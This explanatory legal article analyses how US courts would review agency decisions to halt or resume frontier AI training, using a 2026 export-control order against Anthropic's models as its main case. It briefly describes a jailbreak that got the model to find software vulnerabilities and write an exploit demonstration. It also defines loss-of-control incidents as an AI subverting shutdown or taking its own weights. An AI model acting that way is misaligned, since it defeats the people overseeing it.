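# Judicial review of regulatory decisions to keep or lift a frontier AI halt

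## How US courts review an agency's decision to halt or permit AI development

US federal agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them, and a person or company injured by an agency's decision can usually ask a federal court to check it. This process, called judicial review, works much the same for a decision about artificial intelligence as for one about a power plant or a new drug. The judge checks whether the agency stayed within the law and gave adequate reasons, but does not make a fresh decision about safety. If the agency failed on either point, the judge cancels the decision or sends it back to the agency.

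Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. That definition is too loose for a legal order, and two federal texts from 2026 set different criteria. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency designates a "covered frontier model" by its hacking ability, which officials measure with classified tests. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, instead covers systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. The difference matters for a halt because officials can estimate the cost of computing before a training run starts, but can't test for a dangerous ability until a model exists.

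Here, a halt is a binding government order that stops the training, release or use of frontier models. A resumption decision is an agency's decision to lift or refuse to lift a halt. A halt on training (the long computation that produces a model) prevents the next model from existing, so both sides in a lawsuit must argue from forecasts and from tests on earlier models. A halt on release leaves a finished model that the agency and the developer can both examine. A halt on use withdraws a product that customers already rely on. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic disabled two models for all its customers, according to *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

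### Halts with and without an agency decision

Congress could impose a halt by statute, for example by banning training above a certain size until a fixed date. Courts would then have no agency decision to review, so developers could argue only that the ban violates the Constitution, and only Congress could end it early. If Congress let an agency grant exemptions or declare that the danger had passed, courts could review each of those decisions as they would any other agency decision.

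The main law on judicial review is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), passed in 1946. The Supreme Court has held that the President is not an "agency" under the APA (Congressional Research Service, *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action*, 2025), but courts can still review what departments do to carry out presidential orders. Kaus (2026), a retired California judge, describes a June 2026 example in *Can the Administrative Procedure Act limit rapid executive policy change?* President Trump had ordered changes to exhibits in national parks, and the Secretary of the Interior had put them into effect. A federal judge in Massachusetts reviewed the changes under the APA, found them probably unlawful and ordered the exhibits restored, though an appeals court has since stayed that order. Courts would probably review a presidential order to stop AI training the same way,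 through the actions of whichever department enforced it.

A court has nothing to review when a company chooses to pause its own work, but pauses that are voluntary only in name are harder cases. Executive Order 14409 calls for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in that section may be read to authorize mandatory licences or permits for new models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nevertheless calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October. A developer that held a model back because officials asked it to would have difficulty challenging the request in court. The Congressional Research Service notes that some courts have refused to review agencies' negotiating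 positions and press releases, and nonbinding guidance can also escape review. Informal pressure could therefore delay a release for months without producing an order that a judge could set aside.

Opponents of AI development can also ask a court to impose a halt. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported on November 12 that four nonprofits had asked a San Francisco state court to stop five companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, from developing or deploying new models. The nonprofits rely on California's unfair competition law. The judge would have to weigh the danger using the parties' evidence, without an agency's findings to start from. The other law described in this section applies when an agency has already weighed the danger.

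### An example statute and two decisions

Since Congress has not enacted a halt law for frontier AI, an invented one has to serve. The example statute has two sentences:

> After a loss-of-control incident, the agency may suspend the training of AI models above a set compute threshold. The agency shall allow training to resume when it finds the risk of catastrophic harm acceptably low.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. A loss-of-control incident is an event in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. The U.S. House of Representatives bill's fuller definition covers a system that pursues, outside structured testing, a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by subverting a shutdown mechanism or gaining unauthorized access to its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

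In the example, "may" lets the agency choose whether to suspend training. "Shall" requires it to let training resume, but only "when it finds" that the risk is low enough, and the agency itself makes that finding. The text defines neither "catastrophic harm" nor "acceptably low." It has no deadline, no rule on whether the developer must prove safety or the agency must prove danger, and no clause about courts.

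Lieu's bill is the closest real text, but it would not work as the example. Its list of emergency measures covers stopping a model from running, cutting off users and shutting the system down, but does not mention training. It also contains no test for when an order must end, which is the issue in a resumption dispute. The bill does let a company challenge an emergency order against it directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court.

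Suppose now that an incident has occurred and the agency has suspended all training above the threshold. Some months later a developer applies to resume and submits new safety tests. Two outcomes will recur:

- Decision A: the agency refuses the application.
- Decision B: the agency grants it, over the objections of a safety group and a state.

The developer would want to challenge the refusal, and the safety group and the state would want to challenge the grant.

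### What the Administrative Procedure Act provides

Under section 704 of the APA, as codified in the U.S. Code, courts review "final agency action for which there is no other adequate remedy in a court". Decisions to halt AI development and decisions to permit it are both agency action. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, as reproduced by the National Archives, defines the term to include the grant or denial of "relief", as well as failure to act. Relief includes the grant of a license, authority or exemption, so the definition covers an agency's decision to grant or refuse permission to resume training.

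To be final, a decision must complete the agency's process, so a tentative view does not count, and it must settle rights or obligations or have legal consequences. If agency staff write to the developer asking for another round of tests, the process is not complete and the developer cannot yet sue over the letter. A signed refusal is final because the agency has finished and the developer still may not train. Asking the agency to reconsider does not normally undo finality.

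An agency might try to avoid a lawsuit by never answering the application. Section 706 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code requires a court to "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". The court would ordinarily order the agency to make a decision without dictating what it should be.

Courts judge the decision on the administrative record, which is the evidence and documents the agency had when it decided. For the refusal, that would include the incident report, the developer's test results, the staff's analysis and any outside submissions. A developer that runs a better safety test a month after the refusal normally cannot show it to the judge and must submit it to the agency in a new application. The agency's lawyers also cannot defend the decision with reasons they thought of later, because the court considers only the grounds the agency itself gave.

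A court can rule against an agency's decision because of flaws in the record, without deciding whether the policy was wise. Kaus gives the example of *Sequen v. Albarran*, a June 2026 ruling from California on arrests at immigration courts. The immigration enforcement agency had limited such arrests to avoid frightening people away from their hearings, then dropped the limits without acknowledging the change or addressing that concern. Judge P. Casey Pitts found "a complete lack of decisionmaking" and ruled against the policy without deciding whether the arrests were a good idea. An agency that lifted an AI halt without addressing the incident that had caused it would be vulnerable to the same kind of challenge.

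Section 706 lists six grounds for setting a decision aside. Four of them could matter for the example statute:

- the decision is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful;
- it violates a constitutional right;
- it goes beyond the power that Congress gave the agency;
- the agency skipped a procedure that the law required.

The procedural ground would come up if, for example, the agency issued a general rule defining "acceptably low" as a number without first publishing a proposal and taking comments. The last two grounds are a lack of substantial evidence after a formal hearing and, in unusual cases, facts that the court may try for itself. The example statute does not require a formal hearing, so neither would normally apply. The court must also consider whether an error did any harm, so not every mistake invalidates a decision.

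Three levels of court may be involved. A federal district court hears most challenges first and, in an APA case, usually rules on the agency's record without a trial. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court for Washington, D.C., hears appeals from the district court there and, where Congress allows it, some direct challenges to agency decisions. The Supreme Court chooses which cases to hear, and its reading of federal law binds all the other courts. Because the example statute doesn't mention courts, suits over both decisions would begin in a district court, though not necessarily in Washington. The two June rulings that Kaus describes came from California and Massachusetts.

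### Three questions for the court

Most of the argument in such a case is about whether the agency had the power to make the decision, whether it read the statute correctly, and whether it reasoned adequately. The first two questions both concern the meaning of a law and can overlap, but judges approach them differently.

An agency has only the authority Congress gives it. When it claims authority over something of vast economic or political significance, the major questions doctrine requires that authority to be clear. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a provision letting the Education Department "waive or modify" certain rules did not authorize it to cancel about $430 billion of student loans. The agency in the example has a stronger case because its statute expressly mentions suspending training. It could still run into trouble if it stretched that language, for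 instance to take a finished model off the market. An agency that had no halt law and relied on an older statute written for something else would first have to show that it had the power to act, and might well fail.

Judges owe the agency no deference on what the statute means. For forty years courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, a rule known as Chevron deference, until the Supreme Court overturned it in *Loper Bright* (2024). Judges now decide the single best meaning themselves and give an agency's view only as much weight as they find it persuasive. A large exception, or something close to one, applies when Congress deliberately gives an agency discretion with words like "appropriate" or "reasonable". The court then only sets the outer limits of that discretion and checks that the agency acted reasonably within them. Whether "acceptably low" gives the agency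 this kind of discretion may be the most valuable point either side could win.

The agency has the most discretion on the third question. Under *State Farm* (1983), a Supreme Court case about car safety rules, an agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. A judge may not substitute their own view of the risk for the agency's. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts are sometimes especially deferential to scientific or technical predictions. A finding about the future danger of an AI model is largely a prediction of this kind.

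On the two example decisions, the arguments might run like this:

| Question | Developer's challenge to the refusal (A) | Safety group's and state's challenge to the grant (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | The event was no loss-of-control incident, so the agency could never suspend training | Little to argue, since the statute plainly lets the agency permit resumption |
| Reading of the statute | "Acceptably low" cannot mean close to zero, and "shall" leaves no choice once the risk is low | "Catastrophic harm" includes dangers that the agency wrongly left out |
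| Reasoning | The agency ignored the new safety tests | The agency relied on the developer's own tests and never answered the state's evidence |

An agency's options after losing in court depend on why it lost. If it lacked the power to act, it needs a new law from Congress. If it misread the statute, it has to decide again under the court's interpretation. If only its reasoning was inadequate, it can often reach the same result again with a better explanation, so a developer could win its case against a refusal and still be waiting for permission to train.

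## The June 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States has already imposed and lifted one halt on frontier models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from foreign nationals, and the company switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order on June 30, after daily talks with the company. The order restricted access to finished models but did not forbid Anthropic to train new ones, so it is a better precedent for a halt on release or use than for a halt on training.

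Anthropic had launched the models on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and the company offered it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards and was meant for the general public. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 before the launch and approved its release. If so, the government reversed its decision within three days of the launch.

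### The order

Before issuing the order, the administration asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, according to an official cited in an Axios report that Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by two lawyers who represented a customer suing over the order. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all of them. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

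The department used an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs export controls, sends such a letter to tell one company that it needs a license for a certain kind of transaction. The requirement applies immediately, and the bureau neither publishes the letter nor takes public comments beforehand. It has sent these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before.

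An "is informed" letter also involves fewer officials than an ordinary licensing decision. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications, but they don't have to approve these letters. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through this interagency review and that the law didn't require it, S&P Global (2026) reported.

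The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a license before sending either model out of the country, moving it between or within foreign countries, or releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. The requirement would last until the bureau changed or rescinded it by another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. Unlike the example statute, the letter did not oblige the agency to lift the halt once the risk was low enough.

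Lutnick cited two provisions. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), the 2018 law under which the department restricts exports of civilian technology with military uses. That section allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second is a regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, that lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence.

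The second provision fits the order badly. It applies to users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, but Lutnick restricted access for foreign nationals of every country. He also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Bloomberg saw a copy of the letter and found no explanation in it of why the restrictions were necessary, according to its report in News Times (2026). Lawyers also doubted whether using a model over the internet counts as an export.

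Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick about these gaps on June 18. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) requests the factual basis for the military-intelligence finding and the technical evaluations behind it. It also asks whether the department followed ECRA's interagency and public notice process for identifying emerging technologies. Several other questions concern what criteria the department would use to rescind the order, how long that would take, and who in the administration would decide. One of the four members, Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later.

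### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Both sides agree that the dispute began with a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, but they disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. Rozenshtein reports Sacks as saying that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and the export control as a reluctant last resort.

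An unnamed official gave Axios a different reason, which Transformer also quotes. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. The two explanations lead to different tests for resumption, because Anthropic could end a halt over the jailbreak by fixing it but could do little except wait for the government to improve its defenses.

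Kessler gave a third account in July. He would neither confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. The order "wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global. He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks, and that such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department.

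Anthropic gave its first account on the evening of the order, in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the technique had turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt all new frontier releases.

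Anthropic's June 30 account is more detailed and slightly less favorable to the company. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had gotten Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities. In one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit the flaw, which Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned. Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

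This is good evidence that the demonstration itself gave attackers nothing new. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also sided with Anthropic in an open letter to Lutnick. But the comparison doesn't fully address the government's concern, because Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Officials could reasonably ask whether a technique that got past the safeguards for a harmless task would also work for a harmful one. Anthropic answered that the technique had exposed no such capability and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior. A judge reviewing the order would have wanted to see the department's own evaluation on this point.

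### How the department lifted the order

The department lifted the order in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were now in place for certain trusted partners. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to the organizations listed in an annex. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the annex listed more than 100 organizations, all US companies or federal agencies. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, therefore returned first for government-approved users, while Fable 5, the version built for the public, stayed offline.

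In a second letter to Brown on June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He wrote that Anthropic had "taken steps in close coordination with the US government" to address the risks, according to Frenkel and Swanson. The letter listed three commitments by the company:

- to detect and address security risks in the models proactively;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases;
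- to report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick also kept the option of a second halt by reserving the right to reconsider the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments." Spencer Fane's lawyers note that the letter provides no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. They also write that the terms of the commitments remain undisclosed. Without those terms, outsiders can't tell what would count as a breach.

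Anthropic made a modest technical fix by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. It reported that the classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old safeguards did. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when Lutnick signed the order.

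Anthropic made broader promises on the same day. It would give government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. It would also provide staff and computing power for joint research and work toward a voluntary industry standard. It is unclear how much of this was a concession, because the company described the list as a mix of existing work and new proposals.

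Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. A set of US organizations had regained access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners in the US and abroad.

### The lawsuit

On June 23, while the talks were under way, one customer, Legion LegalTech, sued in the federal district court in Washington (*Legion LegalTech v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225), naming Lutnick among the defendants. Legion builds drafting and case-management software for lawyers on Anthropic's models. It is an American company based in San Jose, but some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada.

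Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported its argument that the order violated the APA and went beyond both ECRA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main law behind US economic sanctions. The company asked the judge to vacate the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction in the meantime. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" because AI was advancing too fast for a company to catch up after a suspension.

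The government withdrew the order one week after Legion filed. Legion then dropped the case, as its lawyers confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), and no court ruled on whether the order was lawful. If Legion had continued, the government would probably have argued that the case was moot because the customer had its model back. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had always been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process," a question that is still open.

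Anthropic does not appear to have sued over the order. Some reports are unclear about this because the company was already in litigation with the government in Washington and California. Those lawsuits concern the Defense Department's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) explains, and Anthropic was not a party to Legion's case. The company's prospectus for its stock market listing also treats the two disputes as separate, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

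Anthropic had reasons to negotiate instead. It called the order a misunderstanding on the first day, and after Legion sued, a spokesperson said the company was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. Lutnick could restore access with a single letter, and a lawsuit might have made him less willing to write it. Bove adds that open conflict with the administration could have endangered the planned listing. A deal was also fairly easy to reach because Anthropic could address the reported jailbreak in about two weeks. A developer facing a halt on all large training runs might have no such fix to offer, and a halt lasting many months would give a court more time to rule.

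The threat of another letter may now be enough to make companies comply with government requests. Kessler told the House committee that companies know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they bypass the government's voluntary process. On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The government had requested this but had not ordered it.

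## Who can sue, and which decisions a court will hear

Before a judge considers whether an agency was right to keep or lift a halt, the government's lawyers will usually argue that the court can't hear the case. They may argue that the plaintiff has no personal stake, that Congress barred courts from hearing that kind of dispute, or that events have already settled the matter. If the judge agrees with any of these arguments, the case ends without a ruling on what the agency did. A developer challenging a refusal (decision A) can overcome these arguments much more easily than a safety group or a state challenging a grant (decision B).

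### Standing

The Constitution allows federal courts to decide only "Cases" and "Controversies", and the Supreme Court derives the rule of standing from those words. To have standing, a plaintiff must show that the challenged decision caused them a concrete injury, or probably will, and that a court order would probably remedy it. The leading recent case is the Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024).

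A developer under a halt has standing almost automatically. The Supreme Court wrote in *Alliance* that standing is "usually easy to establish" when a rule requires or forbids some action by the plaintiff. Here the government has forbidden the developer to train, its computers are idle, and cancelling the refusal would give it another chance at permission. The developer doesn't have to prove that the agency would grant permission the second time. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Court let voters challenge an agency's decision even though the agency might lawfully reach the same result again.

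The plaintiffs in *Alliance* were in the opposite position. Four anti-abortion medical associations and several doctors objected after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed its rules for mifepristone, an abortion drug. In 2016 the agency extended the drug's approved use from seven weeks of pregnancy to ten and cut the required in-person visits from three to one. In 2021 it stopped enforcing the requirement for that one visit. The plaintiffs neither prescribed nor took mifepristone, and the FDA had not told them to do anything. They wanted the agency to restrict other people, as opponents of decision B would.

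Two lower courts let the case proceed, but the Supreme Court unanimously threw it out. The doctors' first argument was that looser rules would cause more complications, forcing emergency doctors to complete abortions against their consciences. The justices agreed that this would be a real injury. But federal law lets doctors refuse, and the plaintiffs could not name one doctor who had been forced to take part since the drug's approval in 2000.

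The doctors also expected to lose time and money to extra patients, lawsuits and higher insurance costs. They had little evidence for this, and the Court also rejected the theory in principle, because even a predictable effect can be too remote from the government's decision. An emergency room doctor, for example, can't challenge a higher speed limit on the ground that it will bring in more crash victims.

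Finally, the associations argued that the FDA had forced them to spend money on studies, petitions and public education. The Court answered that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing". It distinguished a 1982 case in which a landlord had given a housing counseling service false information, which directly obstructed the service's daily work. The Court also rejected the argument that the associations should have standing because nobody else might be able to sue, writing that some questions belong to the political process.

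A typical AI safety group resembles those associations. Its research, comments to the agency and strong views would not give it standing. It could sue on behalf of its members if at least one of them had standing, although Justice Thomas wrote separately in *Alliance* that he doubts the Constitution permits this. That member would have to show how the grant of permission would lead to a personal injury. The first step, from permission to training, is easy to show because the developer applied in order to train. After that, the model would have to escape control or help a criminal, and the resulting harm would have to reach the member.

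The low or unknown probability of that harm is probably a bigger obstacle than the number of people who share the danger. The D.C. Circuit has sometimes accepted a small risk as an injury. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), it heard an environmental group's challenge to a rule on an ozone-depleting pesticide because the rule would probably give skin cancer to a handful of the group's roughly half a million members. A year later, in *Public Citizen v. NHTSA*, the same court required both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm after that increase. Brett Kavanaugh wrote that opinion, and later wrote *Alliance* for the Supreme Court. A one-in-200 chance of catastrophe might persuade a regulator to keep a halt for years, but it is unclear whether a judge would call it substantial. No one has figures for AI comparable to skin cancer rates. A group suing over AI risk would need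 to prove much of its case about the danger just to get a hearing.

### Other possible challengers to resumption

The *Alliance* opinion lists people who can often sue over the regulation of someone else, including competitors, customers and owners of neighboring land. A rival developer might claim that the agency had let a competitor resume on easier terms. Residents near a data center could complain about exhaust from its generators. Under the APA, a plaintiff's interest must also arguably fall within the "zone of interests" that the statute protects. The Supreme Court has called this test undemanding, but a judge might find market share or generator exhaust too far from the example statute's concern with catastrophic harm.

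A famous precedent for states is *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court allowed Massachusetts to challenge the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The state was losing coastal land it owned to the rising sea. The Court held, by 5 votes to 4, that this injury was concrete even though climate change affects everyone, and that the state could sue even if regulation would slow the damage only slightly. It gave the state "special solicitude", partly because Congress had created a right to challenge such refusals.

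The Court was stricter in *United States v. Texas* (2023), ruling 8–1 that Texas and Louisiana lacked standing to challenge federal guidelines that narrowed which immigrants officers should arrest. The states had pointed to the resulting costs of prisons and public services. The Court's main reason was that nobody has a legal right to make the government arrest or prosecute someone else, but the majority also warned that indirect effects on a state's spending are a weak basis for a lawsuit. The state opposing decision B could answer that it is challenging a grant of permission, not a failure to make arrests. It would still need a more specific injury than a general fear of future costs.

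A second mifepristone case is testing the limits of state standing. Louisiana challenged a 2023 FDA decision that formally ended the in-person visit requirement. On May 1, 2026, a panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, found that the state had standing and suspended the decision, according to Religion Clause's *5th Circuit Stays FDA Ruling That Allows Mail Order Delivery of Mifepristone* (2026). Louisiana based its standing on interference with its abortion ban and on emergency care that its Medicaid program had paid for, according to Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court lifts block on mail-order abortion pills*. The Supreme Court lifted the suspension the same month. In September, another Fifth Circuit panel asked Louisiana's lawyer tough questions about standing, Law360's *5th Circ. Appears Skeptical Of La. Abortion Pill Suit* reported.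 The FDA had by then conceded that its earlier approvals lacked adequate consideration, according to the May opinion as reproduced in a filing by the manufacturer Danco (2026), but such a concession does not give anyone standing.

The party best placed to challenge decision B is probably one that the original loss-of-control incident injured. If the AI system had shut down a state's hospital network, for example, the state could point to that damage and argue that resumption made a repeat likely. Past harm is not enough, because a plaintiff who wants to stop future conduct must also show that future injury is likely. But the plaintiff could rely on an event that the agency had thought serious enough to justify a halt, rather than on a long chain of speculation.

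### When only a party may sue

An injury may not be enough to sue if Congress has limited who can go to court. The Supreme Court's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) concerned a 40-year license to store spent nuclear fuel in West Texas. The state and Fasken, a company with cattle and oil wells in the region, objected. The Fifth Circuit cancelled the license, ruling that the commission had no power to grant it. The Supreme Court reversed, 6–3, without deciding whether the commission had that power.

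The APA lets any "person" injured by a decision seek review. The Hobbs Act, which covers nuclear licenses, gives that right to a "party", and the Court read this to mean a party to the agency's own proceeding. Only the applicant and those the commission formally admits are parties to a licensing proceeding. Texas had sent comments on the environmental study but never asked to join. Fasken did ask, but the commission refused because Fasken had not raised a genuine dispute under the commission's rules. Fasken appealed that refusal separately and lost, and the majority would not let it reopen the issue by challenging the license.

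Justice Gorsuch, in dissent, wrote that both had taken part actively enough to count as parties and that the license was plainly illegal. *Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage Coming to an Oil Field Near You* (2026) likewise argues that the Court should have heard them. In the majority's favor, the objectors did have a route into court, and Texas never tried it. But the commission wrote the admission rules that people had to satisfy before they could challenge its decision.

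The example statute has no such clause, so the APA's broader wording applies and neither opponent of decision B needs to have been a party to the agency's proceeding. If Congress used the nuclear model for a halt law, the group and the state would have to learn of the developer's application to resume, ask to join as soon as it was filed, and appeal at once if the agency refused. Commerce and Anthropic settled the June 2026 halt in private talks, so outsiders had no proceeding to join.

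### Decisions exempt from ordinary review

Congress can exempt a class of decisions from the APA, and it did so for export controls. Under section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, functions exercised under ECRA "shall not be subject to" the APA's sections on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review, with two exceptions that concern penalties. Since the June order relied on ECRA, Legion's APA claim would have faced this exemption before a judge considered the jailbreak or any other issue.

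Two kinds of claim survive. One is that the agency violated the Constitution. The other is that it acted ultra vires, meaning entirely beyond its authority. The second sounds like an ordinary argument about what a statute permits, but it is far harder to win. In the D.C. Circuit's *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), FedEx argued that the department could not penalize a carrier for helping an illegal export unknowingly. The court explained that an ultra vires claim is available only if:

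- Congress has not expressly ruled out all judicial review;
- the plaintiff has no other way to get the claim reviewed;
- the agency has plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory".

FedEx met the first two conditions but failed the third. The court said that "garden-variety" mistakes of law or fact do not count. *Contrary to National Security*, a law journal article on export restrictions, suggests that the company might have done better under the APA. The trial judge also considered and rejected a constitutional claim by FedEx.

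Eleven days after the FedEx ruling, the D.C. Circuit applied the test again in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022). Commerce had restricted exports to Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, over alleged forced labor. The company argued that the section of ECRA on restricted foreign parties mentions weapons and terrorism but not human rights. The court relied on a catch-all provision that permits "any other action" necessary to carry out the law unless something else prohibits it. It also doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations can ever support an ultra vires claim.

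That last doubt matters for the June order, whose clearest legal defect was its poor fit with the regulation Lutnick cited. A judge applying the APA could cancel an order for that reason alone, but in an ultra vires case the challenger would need to find a clear prohibition in ECRA itself, and the government would cite the catch-all. The test doesn't seem to be getting easier to meet. In the nuclear case, the Supreme Court repeated the D.C. Circuit's comparison of such claims to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in football.

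In 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the President powers over industry, to demand reports from AI developers. Section 4559 of Title 50 exempts regulations under that law from the procedural sections of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), but not from its sections on judicial review. A developer could therefore bring an ordinary APA case against an agency's order under the Defense Production Act. That law's separate provisions on foreign investment do bar review of some presidential decisions.

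Review is also unavailable where a decision is "committed to agency discretion by law". In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution asked the FDA to act against the use of drugs that were not approved for lethal injection, and the agency refused. The Supreme Court held that courts presumptively cannot review a refusal to enforce, because an agency has to choose where to spend its resources and isn't using its coercive power against anyone when it does nothing. The presumption can be overcome if the statute specifies when the agency is to act.

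Under the example statute, the agency "may" suspend training after an incident. If it chose not to, or if it ignored a developer that trained in breach of the halt, a safety group would almost certainly have no case. The group could instead petition for a general rule. Courts do review an agency's refusal to make one, as in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, but very deferentially. Decisions A and B are different because the agency has ruled on an application, and the phrase "acceptably low" gives the court at least some standard to judge the ruling by. If a halt law instead let training resume when the agency "deems it advisable", a refusal could be nearly unreviewable. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court found nothing to review, apart from constitutional claims, where a law let the CIA director dismiss employees whenever he deemed it advisable.

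Congress could also give the decision to the President. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), Massachusetts sued after the census lost it a seat in the House of Representatives. The Commerce Secretary had reported the population count to the President, who sent the allocation of seats to Congress. The Supreme Court held that the APA does not cover the President, and that the Secretary's report was not final because the President could still change it. If a halt law had the agency recommend resumption and the President decide, neither step would be open to APA review. A developer could still raise constitutional objections or challenge a department's enforcement of the halt.

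### When the agency never answers

A developer whose application goes unanswered can sue over unreasonable delay, but such claims are hard to win. Courts judge them mostly by six considerations from a 1984 D.C. Circuit case, *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC*, known as the TRAC factors:

- The time an agency takes must follow a "rule of reason."
- A timetable in the statute may supply that rule.
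- Delay is less tolerable when human health and welfare are at stake than in economic regulation.
- The court considers what other work the agency would have to put aside.
- The court considers whose interests the delay harms, and how badly.
- The agency need not have acted in bad faith.

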